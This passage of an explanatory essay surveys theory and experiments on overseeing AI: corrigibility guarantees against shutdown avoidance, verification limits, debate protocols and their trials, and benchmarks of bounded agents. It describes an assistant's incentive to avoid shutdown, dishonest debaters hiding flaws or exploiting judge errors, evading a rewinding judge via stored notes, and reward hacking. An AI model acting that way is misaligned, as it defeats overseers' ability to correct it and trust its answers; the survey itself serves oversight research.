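An assistant that looks ahead may have a reason to avoid shutdown. If it earns seven points each time it waits for approval, and these points stop after a shutdown, staying switched on becomes valuable. Nayebi limits this effect by discounting later rewards. If γ is the value of a reward one round away relative to an immediate one, the proof requires every safety margin to exceed

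2 · (largest possible total score in one round) · γ/(1 − γ)

Suitable weights can exist only if γ is below 1/9, a stricter limit than the 1/3 that the paper gives for the most favourable case. This is because the safety margin for caution can't exceed the caution weight, and the three terms above caution must have larger weights, so the largest total is more than four times the caution weight. An assistant with γ below 1/9 values a reward two rounds away at less than 2% of an immediate one. For larger γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards but doesn't work out a guarantee.

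The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ = 0.05, it is 5 × 10¹¹ times as large for ten rounds as for one, because late rounds count for so little that even a nearly optimal plan can include a lapse in one. If the assistant makes no errors, the bound is zero for any number of rounds. A separate bound covers gradual loss of control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Over ten rounds, it allows a chance of up to 96% that the loss exceeds 0.9, even if none of the failures above occurs.

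### Objections and assumptions

In the one-round game, waiting fully satisfies the deference term and leaves nothing to improve. This answers critics of strict priorities, who argue that an agent would put all its effort into tiny improvements in the top term and never reach its task. The answer is weaker for an assistant that adds up its deference over future rounds.

Another criticism is that the five terms don't include keeping people alive, even though only living people can correct the agent. A designer can add this to the goals that the caution term protects, or give it the same priority as the off switch.

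Nayebi also proves that no single reward can satisfy all five criteria in every environment where the agent can permanently replace its reward with a larger constant and some catastrophic states have positive rewards. The weighted sum is a single reward too, but Nayebi's assistant avoids this impossibility result because of what the sum's terms reward and because its game has no action that replaces the reward.

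The accuracy assumption is harder to defend. The proof requires the learned total to be nearly right in every possible situation, including the rarest ones, so a small average error isn't enough. But Nayebi argues in discussing reward hacking that bounded agents can't cover rare states.

Nayebi calls this the first implementable framework for corrigibility. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) had already described agents that meet all five criteria. It also gives an example in which such an agent is less corrigible than its designers would like, so the criteria may be incomplete.

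### Testing for corrigibility

No program can decide for every agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility, so Nayebi proposes checking a limited number of steps. The judge simulates the agent repeatedly and accepts it if the estimated rate of violations is below 1/4. Nayebi states that this test decides in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero, but an agent that misbehaves in 10% of runs would usually pass. To have a 95% chance of seeing a violation that occurs once in a million runs, the judge needs about three million runs.

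An exact test would be much harder to build. An agent could set the variables of a logical formula at random and misbehave only if those values satisfy the formula. A fast and reliable test for all such agents would also solve satisfiability, as would fast exact inference in Bayesian networks.

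## Checking a stronger agent with a weaker judge

Corrigibility, like almost every property of what programs do, is undecidable in general. But a judge can check a lot if the agent has to supply a proof or answer questions.

### Properties that no checker can decide

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program outputs, and some programs have it while others don't, no checker can decide for every program whether it has the property.

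No checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever prints a certain password. For any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P with its output switched off and then prints the password. Q prints the password if and only if P stops, so such a checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For other properties, Q runs P with its output switched off and then behaves like some program that has the property. If a program that runs forever without output already has the property, the proof instead uses the property of not having it.

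Rice's theorem applies to checkers that must be right about every program, so a designer can still write programs that are easy to check. For example, every program stops if it is written in a language that fixes a limit for each loop before the loop starts. A judge can also require a formal proof of safety with each program. Such a judge rejects some safe programs but never accepts an unsafe one, as long as the proof covers the right property.

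### Checking neural networks

A neural network of fixed size always finishes its calculation, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it, but checking it can still take far too long. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, reports that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for networks of ReLU nodes, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

A small construction shows why the problem is hard. Take a 3-SAT formula in which no clause contains the same variable twice. Let each variable x be an input between 0 and 1, and let "not x" have the value 1 − x. The network computes

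Σ max(0, 1 − sum of the values in the clause) + Σ (x − max(0, 2x − 1))

where the first sum runs over the clauses and the second over the variables. The second sum is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The first is then zero only if every clause is true. A satisfying assignment therefore gives an output of 0. If there is none, the output is at least 1 for all inputs, because moving an input away from 0 or 1 adds at least as much to the second sum as it can take from a false clause. A fast program that could always verify "the output never falls below 1/2" would therefore solve satisfiability.

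*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is hard even for a network with one hidden layer and one output, and even if the judge cares only about a small region of inputs.

*Reluplex* nevertheless proved several properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 ReLU nodes, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive nodes. The program avoids checking most of them by fixing a node's state only when necessary. The field now has an annual contest, and in 2025 eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

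These tools need an exact formula for the property, and nobody has one for "this answer is honest". Testing is also limited because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer could plant flaws in a network that no efficient test can find.

### Proofs by questioning

Answers to NP problems can be much easier to check than to find, and a judge who can ask random questions can check far more than NP.

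In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker judge of a claim. The proof is complete if an honest prover can convince the judge of every true claim, and sound if every prover has at most a small chance of convincing the judge of a false one. Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, states that a polynomial-time judge can check the answer to any PSPACE problem with such a proof.

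The main tool is the sum-check protocol. In the earlier example of three switches, five of the eight settings obey the rules "a or b is on" and "b or c is on". The polynomial

g(a, b, c) = (a + b − ab) · (b + c − bc)

equals 1 for those five settings and 0 for the others, so its sum over all eight is 5. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 6. The judge does all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

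1. The judge asks for the sum over b and c alone, as a formula in a. The right answer is a + 2.
2. The judge checks that the formula's values at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to the claimed total. The right formula gives 2 + 3 = 5, so the prover has to send a wrong one, such as 2a + 2, which gives 2 + 4 = 6.
3. The judge picks a random number from 0 to 100, such as 7, and substitutes it for a. The wrong formula gives 16, while the right one gives 9.
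4. The prover now has to defend the false claim that g(7, b, c) adds up to 16 over the four settings of b and c.

Two different straight lines meet at most once, so at most one of the 101 numbers lets the prover escape detection in this round. The judge then repeats this for b and c, and finally calculates g at one point to check the last claim. The chance that the judge misses the lie is at most 4 in 101.

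For a formula with 100 variables and 400 three-variable clauses, the judge needs 100 rounds instead of having to check 2¹⁰⁰ settings. If the arithmetic uses a prime above 2¹⁰⁰, the chance of missing a lie is at most about 10⁻²⁷. But an honest prover who adds up the settings one by one still has to go through all 2¹⁰⁰.

The final calculation evaluates g at numbers such as 7, which mean neither "on" nor "off". A formula can be evaluated at these numbers, but a rule like "a person finds this contract fair" cannot. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE is false in general when the computation can consult a black box such as human judgment. They address this by having two provers compete.

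### Debate between unbounded agents

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents to argue in front of a human judge. Each agent answers a question, and then they take turns making short statements. The judge picks as the winner the agent that said the most true and useful things.

They proved that if both debaters play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can decide any question in PSPACE. Every such question translates into a game, like the earlier one with a logical formula, that the first player can win exactly when the answer is "yes". The debaters play this game, and the judge only runs a fast program at the end to determine the winner.

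For example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, although there are only six. Bob can expose the lie as follows:

1. Alice says that four of the primes are between 0 and 7 and three between 8 and 15. Bob challenges the upper half, which contains only 11 and 13.
2. Alice says that one is between 8 and 11 and two between 12 and 15. Bob challenges the upper half again.
3. Alice says that one is 12 or 13 and the other is 14 or 15. Bob challenges the second pair.
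4. Alice says that 15 is prime, and the judge checks that it isn't.

For numbers of up to 200 bits, the debate takes 200 rounds, and the judge still tests only one number. But Bob has to know which half contains the lie. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps for numbers this large, which no real agent could finish. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have "arbitrary computational power".

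Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that, with such debaters, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If a logic circuit with a million gates can answer the question, 23 bits are enough. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads the 20 bits that identify the gate, one bit for its value and one for each of its two inputs.

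### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Irving and colleagues' hope for real agents depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In trials with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*) found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it is a serious difficulty for the claim.

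Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large random primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number isn't prime, so Bob knows that Alice is wrong about some range. He would have to find a factor to know which one, and no known method can do this in a practical amount of time. If he guesses, Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again.

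Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. Bob would win easily if he had unlimited computing power, but if he has only as much as Alice, he almost always loses, even though he is right.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, avoids this problem by making Alice write down every step. A model that drafts a contract, for example, must also write out the reasoning behind every passage. Bob points to one step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

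If the argument has a million steps, an honest Alice needs somewhat more than a million steps of computation, and an honest Bob needs about as many to check her work. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgments, however long the argument is. The honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. But the protocol works only for arguments that a person could check in full, given enough time.

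People also disagree. In an example from the paper, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of people would find a flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

This version requires that small errors don't add up too much. If every predicted probability is off by at most 0.001, the probability of the final answer must change by at most 0.001 · K, for some constant K. The number of human judgments grows as K² but doesn't depend on the length of the argument. The published protocol still needs 192 · (150K)² · ln 100 judgments of a disputed step, or about 20 million for K = 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a computer-checked proof with different constants. An honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, and taking the majority vote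 of about 65 repetitions raises this to 95%.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate again lets Alice leave out most of the argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in the next round. A person judges the last subclaim.

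Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. Her reward is proportional to Bob's error, so she gains little by hiding the flaw.

An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ·ε. If a conclusion needs the support of a majority of studies and two thirds support it, ρ is 4. If it needs all q steps to be right, ρ is q.

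If ρ = 4 and Bob's estimate for the main claim is off by 0.8, he can hide this only by being off by at least 0.2 on some subclaim, then by 0.05 on one at the next level, and so on. The stakes grow by a factor of four at each level, so the smaller errors don't reduce his loss. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original definition of stability that had invalidated the main theorem.

An honest Alice has to know the answer to every subclaim she raises, but Bob's task can be much larger. Suppose there are five levels with ten subclaims each, questions are 1,000 bits long, ρ = 4 and the theorem's hidden constant is 1. To guarantee that training leaves Alice wrong on fewer than 5% of questions, the theorem allows Bob a circuit with about 5 × 10²⁵ gates, each of which may run Alice's program. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, because it constructs him by correcting his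 estimates against the right answers, which nobody has.

The guarantee holds on average over a distribution of questions. If training reaches the intended equilibrium, Alice answers most questions correctly, but the judge can still pick the wrong side in a particular debate.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either picks a subclaim for the next round or shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses.

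To measure sensitivity, Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total for all the subclaims is ρ, the same number as in the definition of stability. Bob uses weights that add up to ρ and picks a subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ without needing to know where they are.

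For example, suppose a claim depends on what most of 99 papers say, and Alice says that 66 support it. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9, and if he picks one at random, he finds an error at least 26% of the time. With three levels like this, he catches a false claim in at least 1.7% of debates, so 174 debates give him a 95% chance of catching it. Each debate needs one human judgment, whereas checking the full tree would take 970,299 judgments.

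No protocol that treats the human judge as a black box can do much better. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound, which in this example is 53 judgments for 95% reliability, even if Bob is honest and helps the judge.

If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support her, one error reverses the result. ρ is then 50, so she loses under any limit on ρ below 50, even if she is right. Her claim about the 600-digit number fails in the same way, but so does a correct mathematical proof in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for such subclaims.

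The table compares the protocols for arguments with T steps, or with d levels of q subclaims each. It omits constants and logarithmic factors. In the fourth row, n is the length of the question and η is the allowed error in the average reward.

| Protocol | What the honest side computes | What the judge needs | Condition | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | No limit | Polynomial time | Both sides play optimally | The right answer to any PSPACE question |
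| Doubly-efficient debate, fixed judgments | T steps | A fixed number of human judgments | A person could check the whole argument | The honest side always wins |
| Doubly-efficient debate, varying judgments | K²·T steps | K² human judgments | The same, and errors grow at most K-fold | The honest side wins with probability 3/5 |
| Prover-estimator debate | Alice: q answers per level. Bob: q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² steps | One human judgment per debate | A correct argument with a low ρ | Right answers earn more on average |
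| Li and colleagues' protocol | Alice: q answers per level. Bob: the weights | One human judgment in each of about ρᵈ debates | A correct argument with a low ρ | Bob catches any false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ per debate |

With 99 subclaims, the estimator's bound contains a factor of 2²⁹⁷. Bob's weights are easy to find for a majority vote because all the papers count equally, but a more complicated rule could require considering up to 2⁹⁹ sets of errors.

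### Checking without an honest opponent

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two agents of equal ability, at least one of which tells the truth. They return to a single prover and require the computation to be robust, meaning that changing a small share of the human judgments can't change the result. If the result can be wrong only when more than 10% of the judgments are wrong, checking 44 judgments at random exposes a wrong result with a probability of about 99%.

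The judge also has to make sure that the prover doesn't adapt its record of the computation to the questions. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the prover is an AI model whose state the judge can save. The judge restores that state before each new question, so no answer can depend on the other questions. This fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the judge doesn't restore.

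One test used a small image classifier in place of the human judge. In computations with up to 67 million queries to the classifier, the protocol needed a median of about 76 queries. But it saved time only for computations with more than about seven million queries.

Robustness rules out many of the same arguments that stability does. Chen and colleagues explain that if the result depends on every judgment being right, the judge in any single-prover protocol must check them all.

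### When the judge is wrong

All these theorems treat the human judge's answers as the standard of truth, much as the corrigibility guarantee relies on the person who approves the agent's actions.

Debate can make a judge's errors more harmful, because a debater can look for them. Suppose a person consistently misjudges one step in a thousand. A correct million-step argument then contains about a thousand steps where a dishonest Bob can object and win. Asking more people doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list such systematic errors as an open problem.

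A good speaker might also persuade a judge to accept a false claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes accepting a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is one half and the checks are independent, a false claim passes ten checks about one time in a thousand. This reduces the effect of persuasion, but the checks still have to be right.

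Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume "good human input" in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They note that instability makes a protocol less useful but not less safe, because the protocol returns no answer. Bad human input is more serious because it can reward wrong answers.

According to Buhl and colleagues, a developer who relies on debate must also show that training has come close to the intended equilibrium, that the system rarely makes mistakes there, that its error rate won't rise during use, and that the remaining errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome. The theorems mainly support the claim that mistakes are rare at equilibrium. A system that is wrong once in a thousand decisions makes about ten mistakes in 10,000, so the developer needs a separate argument that none of them would be catastrophic.

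## Experiments with bounded agents on problems that are hard in theory

Most of the limits described so far apply to the worst case or to agents that must be exactly optimal. Researchers have measured how well working systems, which are held to weaker standards, do at universal prediction, repeated decisions, planning, satisfiability and debate.

### Approximating universal agents

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), by Joel Veness and colleagues, describes MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent they built that simplifies AIXI in two ways. First, its hypotheses are only trees that predict the next bit from the most recent bits, rather than all programs. A method called context tree weighting averages over all such trees up to a chosen depth without listing them. Second, MC-AIXI-CTW simulates a sample of futures and concentrates on the promising ones, rather than weighing every possible future.

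The agent started each game without knowing the rules. The table gives the resources it needed for nearly optimal play on an eight-core workstation.

| Game | Moves of experience | Simulations per move | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 seconds |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 seconds |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 seconds |

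In the Tiger problem, one door hides a reward of 10 and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. Listening subtracts 1 and identifies the correct door 85% of the time. Opening the indicated door loses 6.5 on average after one signal but gains about 6.7 after two matching signals, so the agent has to plan several steps ahead.

The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ states, in which the agent saw only 16 bits of information about its surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Its score improved with more experience and more simulations.

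The convergence theorem for this agent covers only environments in which the next observation depends on a fixed number of recent ones and every mistake is recoverable. In Pac-Man, the agent's trees used only the last 96 bits of history, which cover less than four moves. That is too little to track which food it had already eaten, so the theorem doesn't explain its success. The agent also explored by choosing moves at random, almost always at first and still about 37% of the time after 100,000 moves. It could recover from bad random moves because the game restarts whenever a ghost catches Pac-Man.

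Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) later trained neural networks to imitate Solomonoff's predictor in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained the networks to predict the output. The outputs therefore follow a time-limited version of Solomonoff's prior. A network with the lowest possible average loss on such data would make the same predictions as a Bayesian who starts from that prior.

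Larger networks came closer to this ideal. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models, and the largest one matched the optimal predictor on a simpler family of sources for which that predictor is known. But transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols did badly on sequences of 1,024, and prediction was harder when the underlying program was longer. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal.

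### Measured regret

Language models have no proved regret bound, but researchers can measure their regret. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and other models the past losses of every option and asked for a probability for each option in the next round. For most random or slowly changing losses, and in most repeated games, the models' regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. In a 500-round test with random losses, where GPT-4o saw only running totals, its regret after t rounds grew roughly as t^0.85, compared with t^0.52 for a learner that follows the perturbed leader. Doubling the number of rounds multiplied GPT-4o's regret by about 1.8 and the other learner's by about 1.4.

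GPT-4 also did well on the alternating losses that defeat a learner who always follows the leader, because it noticed the pattern. Two small changes were enough to make it fail:

- In one test, the better option still alternated, but the losses included random noise.
- In the other, an adversary looked at GPT-4's probabilities in each round and gave a loss of 10 to the option it favoured and 0 to the other.

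In both tests, Park and colleagues could not rule out that regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. In the second test, the two options' losses always add up to 10 per round, so the better option loses at most 5 per round on average. A learner that puts 60% probability on its favourite option loses 6 per round, so its regret is at least 1 per round, while a learner that stays close to 50% has almost no regret.

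Park and colleagues then trained small transformers to minimize regret directly, and the trained models had sublinear regret on both sequences. They also proved that training a single-layer transformer this way can produce a known low-regret algorithm. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the method to swap regret, again for a single layer.

An agent that sees only the result of its own choice also has to explore, and language models tend to stop exploring too soon. According to *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Gemma2 27B reasoned correctly about what to do 87% of the time, but in 58% of those cases it took the option that had looked best so far. Fine-tuning on rewards lowered the regret of smaller Gemma2 models. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models had 50 rounds to learn which of two other agents was better at a task.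 They usually committed to one agent within the first few rounds, and in many of the 30 runs they chose the worse one. A standard exploration algorithm mostly chose the better agent.

Average regret can fall even as this problem gets worse. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that after training on such tasks, models had lower regret over 300 rounds but were more likely to abandon the best option and never return to it.

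### Planning

PlanBench, a 2023 benchmark, includes block-stacking problems with at most five blocks and shortest plans of at most 16 steps. Language models of that time could not solve them reliably. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems from eight domains, including some with up to 477 blocks, and used a program to check every plan. The table includes results from a 2026 revision. The last column shows results on problems in which random strings replace all meaningful names.

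| Solver | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a common classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

Results differed widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 block-stacking problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 29, but on planetary rover problems Gemini solved only 16 and Maidu solved 31. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the language models in the study, requires more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory.

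These results are compatible with the hardness theorems because any valid plan counted, however long. On block-stacking problems, Gemini often used a cruder version of the easy method, first putting even correctly placed blocks on the table.

Finding the shortest plan is harder than finding a valid one. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro block-stacking problems with a known shortest plan. Gemini solved some with more than 100 goal blocks optimally, while the planner LAMA began to fail at around 25 and an optimal planner solved none within its 60-second limit. But across the series, Gemini found a valid plan only about 58% of the time and a shortest plan 21% of the time. When each tower contained two goal blocks, which makes the order of moves matter more, the share of shortest plans fell to 10%.

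The choice of problems can also favour one kind of solver. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) used 48 block-stacking problems chosen to be hard for classical planners. GPT-5.2 solved all 48, and the classical planner Fast Downward solved 13.

The clearest data on plan length come from *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, October 2026), which tested seven models on sliding puzzles on a 4-by-4 board. Each model had to write the whole solution in one reply, without tools. The columns for 10 and 40 moves give the share of rule-abiding plans that reached the goal. The last column gives the share of all plans that did so on boards with two or three blocked cells.

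| Model | Shortest solution of 10 moves | 40 moves | 50 or 60 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 77% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93% | 80% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85% | 42% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 32% | 12% |

The three best models always reached the goal, but their solutions became less efficient as the boards required more moves. The shortest solution was on average 82% as long as Astra's on boards that required 30 moves, 63% on those that required 40, and 45% on those that required 50 or 60. Cheng and Ling used only boards that can be solved without ever moving a tile further from its place, so that they could be sure of the minimum number of moves. Other boards may be harder.

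Strong models still fail often on other planning tasks. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), where agents have to find and combine tools from a very large collection, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, 77%, and most other models were below 60%. In *MindTopo* (2026), a set of puzzles about spatial connections, every model did worse at planning than at answering reasoning questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, averaged 60% on planning and 73% on reasoning.

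### Satisfiability solvers

Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely check chip designs and software with satisfiability solvers, and the formulas can be very large. Most of these solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver picks a value for a variable, derives what follows, and learns a new rule whenever it reaches a contradiction.

Suppose a formula with many variables includes the clauses

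(not a or b), (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

If the solver sets a to true, the first two clauses force b and c to be true, which violates the third. The solver then records that a must be false. This doesn't depend on any other variable, so if the formula has 50 more variables, the solver never has to retry a as true with any of their 2⁵⁰ possible settings.

Formulas from engineering often contain many such short chains of consequences, so a formula's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. A small formula about fitting pigeons into holes can take such a solver longer than a huge one describing a chip.

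In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis "will never beat" conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). Szeider's analysis of the algorithm's settings supports this prediction. If he is right, the algorithm is useless in practice, even though it has a better proved bound than CDCL, the method people use.

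### Debate trials

Trials of debate have had mixed results (Carro, Mester and colleagues, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, but the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When debaters lacked this advantage, debate did not consistently help.

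Later trials used topics on which judges already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy did not help. Language models that imitated particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

Carro and colleagues' own trials involved 507 people and ten unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, and each judge read a single debate. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. The accuracy of a weighted vote among several judges rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

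Even so, people who had read a debate were right only slightly more often than a coin flip would be. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges, which would give a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The improvement is statistically significant, but accuracy after debate may not be above chance.

Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance. When several similar models discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. This is evidence against the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, although Carro and colleagues found the opposite pattern in panels of different models.

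Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one's answers. One strong model solved a programming or logic problem, another criticized the answer, and a weaker model judged it. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism rather than trusting it, though this explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

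More rounds can matter in training, where the debaters learn from the judge's verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares training with an answer alone, an answer and a critique, and an answer, a critique and a rebuttal. With a weakened judge, each extra turn improved accuracy, and training with a rebuttal nearly matched training with a normal judge and no rebuttal. In both setups, however, the judge's verdicts became less reliable as training continued. Training is a harder test of debate than showing a judge debates from untrained models, because it rewards whatever persuades the judge.

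### Track records and proofs

A good test record puts an upper limit on how often a system is likely to fail on similar problems. Astra solved all 320 of Cheng and Ling's main boards in every attempt. If these boards are a random sample, we can say with 95% confidence that Astra fails on at most about 0.9% of such boards. The result gives no limit for boards generated in another way or chosen for their difficulty.

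Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how far a trained predictor's worst-case error can exceed its average error. Suppose a network's expected total log loss is at most η bits above the ideal Bayesian predictor's. Its extra prediction error, averaged over environments drawn from the training prior, is then at most a constant times η. But in an environment with prior weight w, the extra error can be on the order of η/w.

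For example, a sequence might have an opening with a probability of one in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion, under the ideal predictor. Suppose the network is changed to predict the next 10.7 million bits after this opening by tossing a coin, but is otherwise unchanged. Because the opening is so rare, the change adds at most 0.01 bits to the expected loss, and an ordinary test would almost certainly miss it. In an environment that always produces the opening, however, the network makes about five million wrong guesses that a good predictor could avoid.

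The error is much smaller if no environment is more than C times as likely in use as in training. Ignoring constants, the bound is then log C + C·η, or about 8 for C = 100 and η = 0.01. Li and Teng conclude that developers can protect rare but important tasks by including more of them in the training data. This requires knowing in advance which tasks those are.

Researchers disagree about whether to trust an algorithm that has worked well but has only an exponential bound on the resources it may need. Some argue that users can see whether it is working and don't need a proof if nobody is trying to make it fail. Others object that a later task may happen to be hard, or that conditions may change and make many tasks harder at once. Users could watch for this and then use more computation or switch to another method.

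This response is convincing for satisfiability solvers. A user can tell when a solver is taking too long and can quickly check any assignment it returns. Many solvers can also produce a checkable proof that no assignment exists. A hard formula may therefore waste time, but it need not lead to a wrong answer that goes undetected.

This argument is less convincing for a judge in a debate, who may accept a false claim without noticing anything unusual. It fails for an agent that may enter a trap, because by the time anyone sees the problem, it is too late to switch methods. It also fails if an attacker chooses the inputs. Someone who multiplies two large secret primes and writes the factoring problem as a formula can produce as many hard cases as they like, even for a solver that has done well on chip designs.
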